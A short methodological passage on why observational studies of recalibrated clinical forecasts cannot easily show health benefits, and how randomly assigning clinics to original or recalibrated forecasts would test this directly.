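Observational studies can show that forecasts were miscalibrated in a particular place and period, and that forecasts corrected using earlier cases would have matched later outcomes better. They can't easily show that recalibration improved health, because treatments, patients and referral rules change at the same time. A direct test would randomly assign clinics to receive either the original or the recalibrated forecasts, then compare their patients' outcomes.
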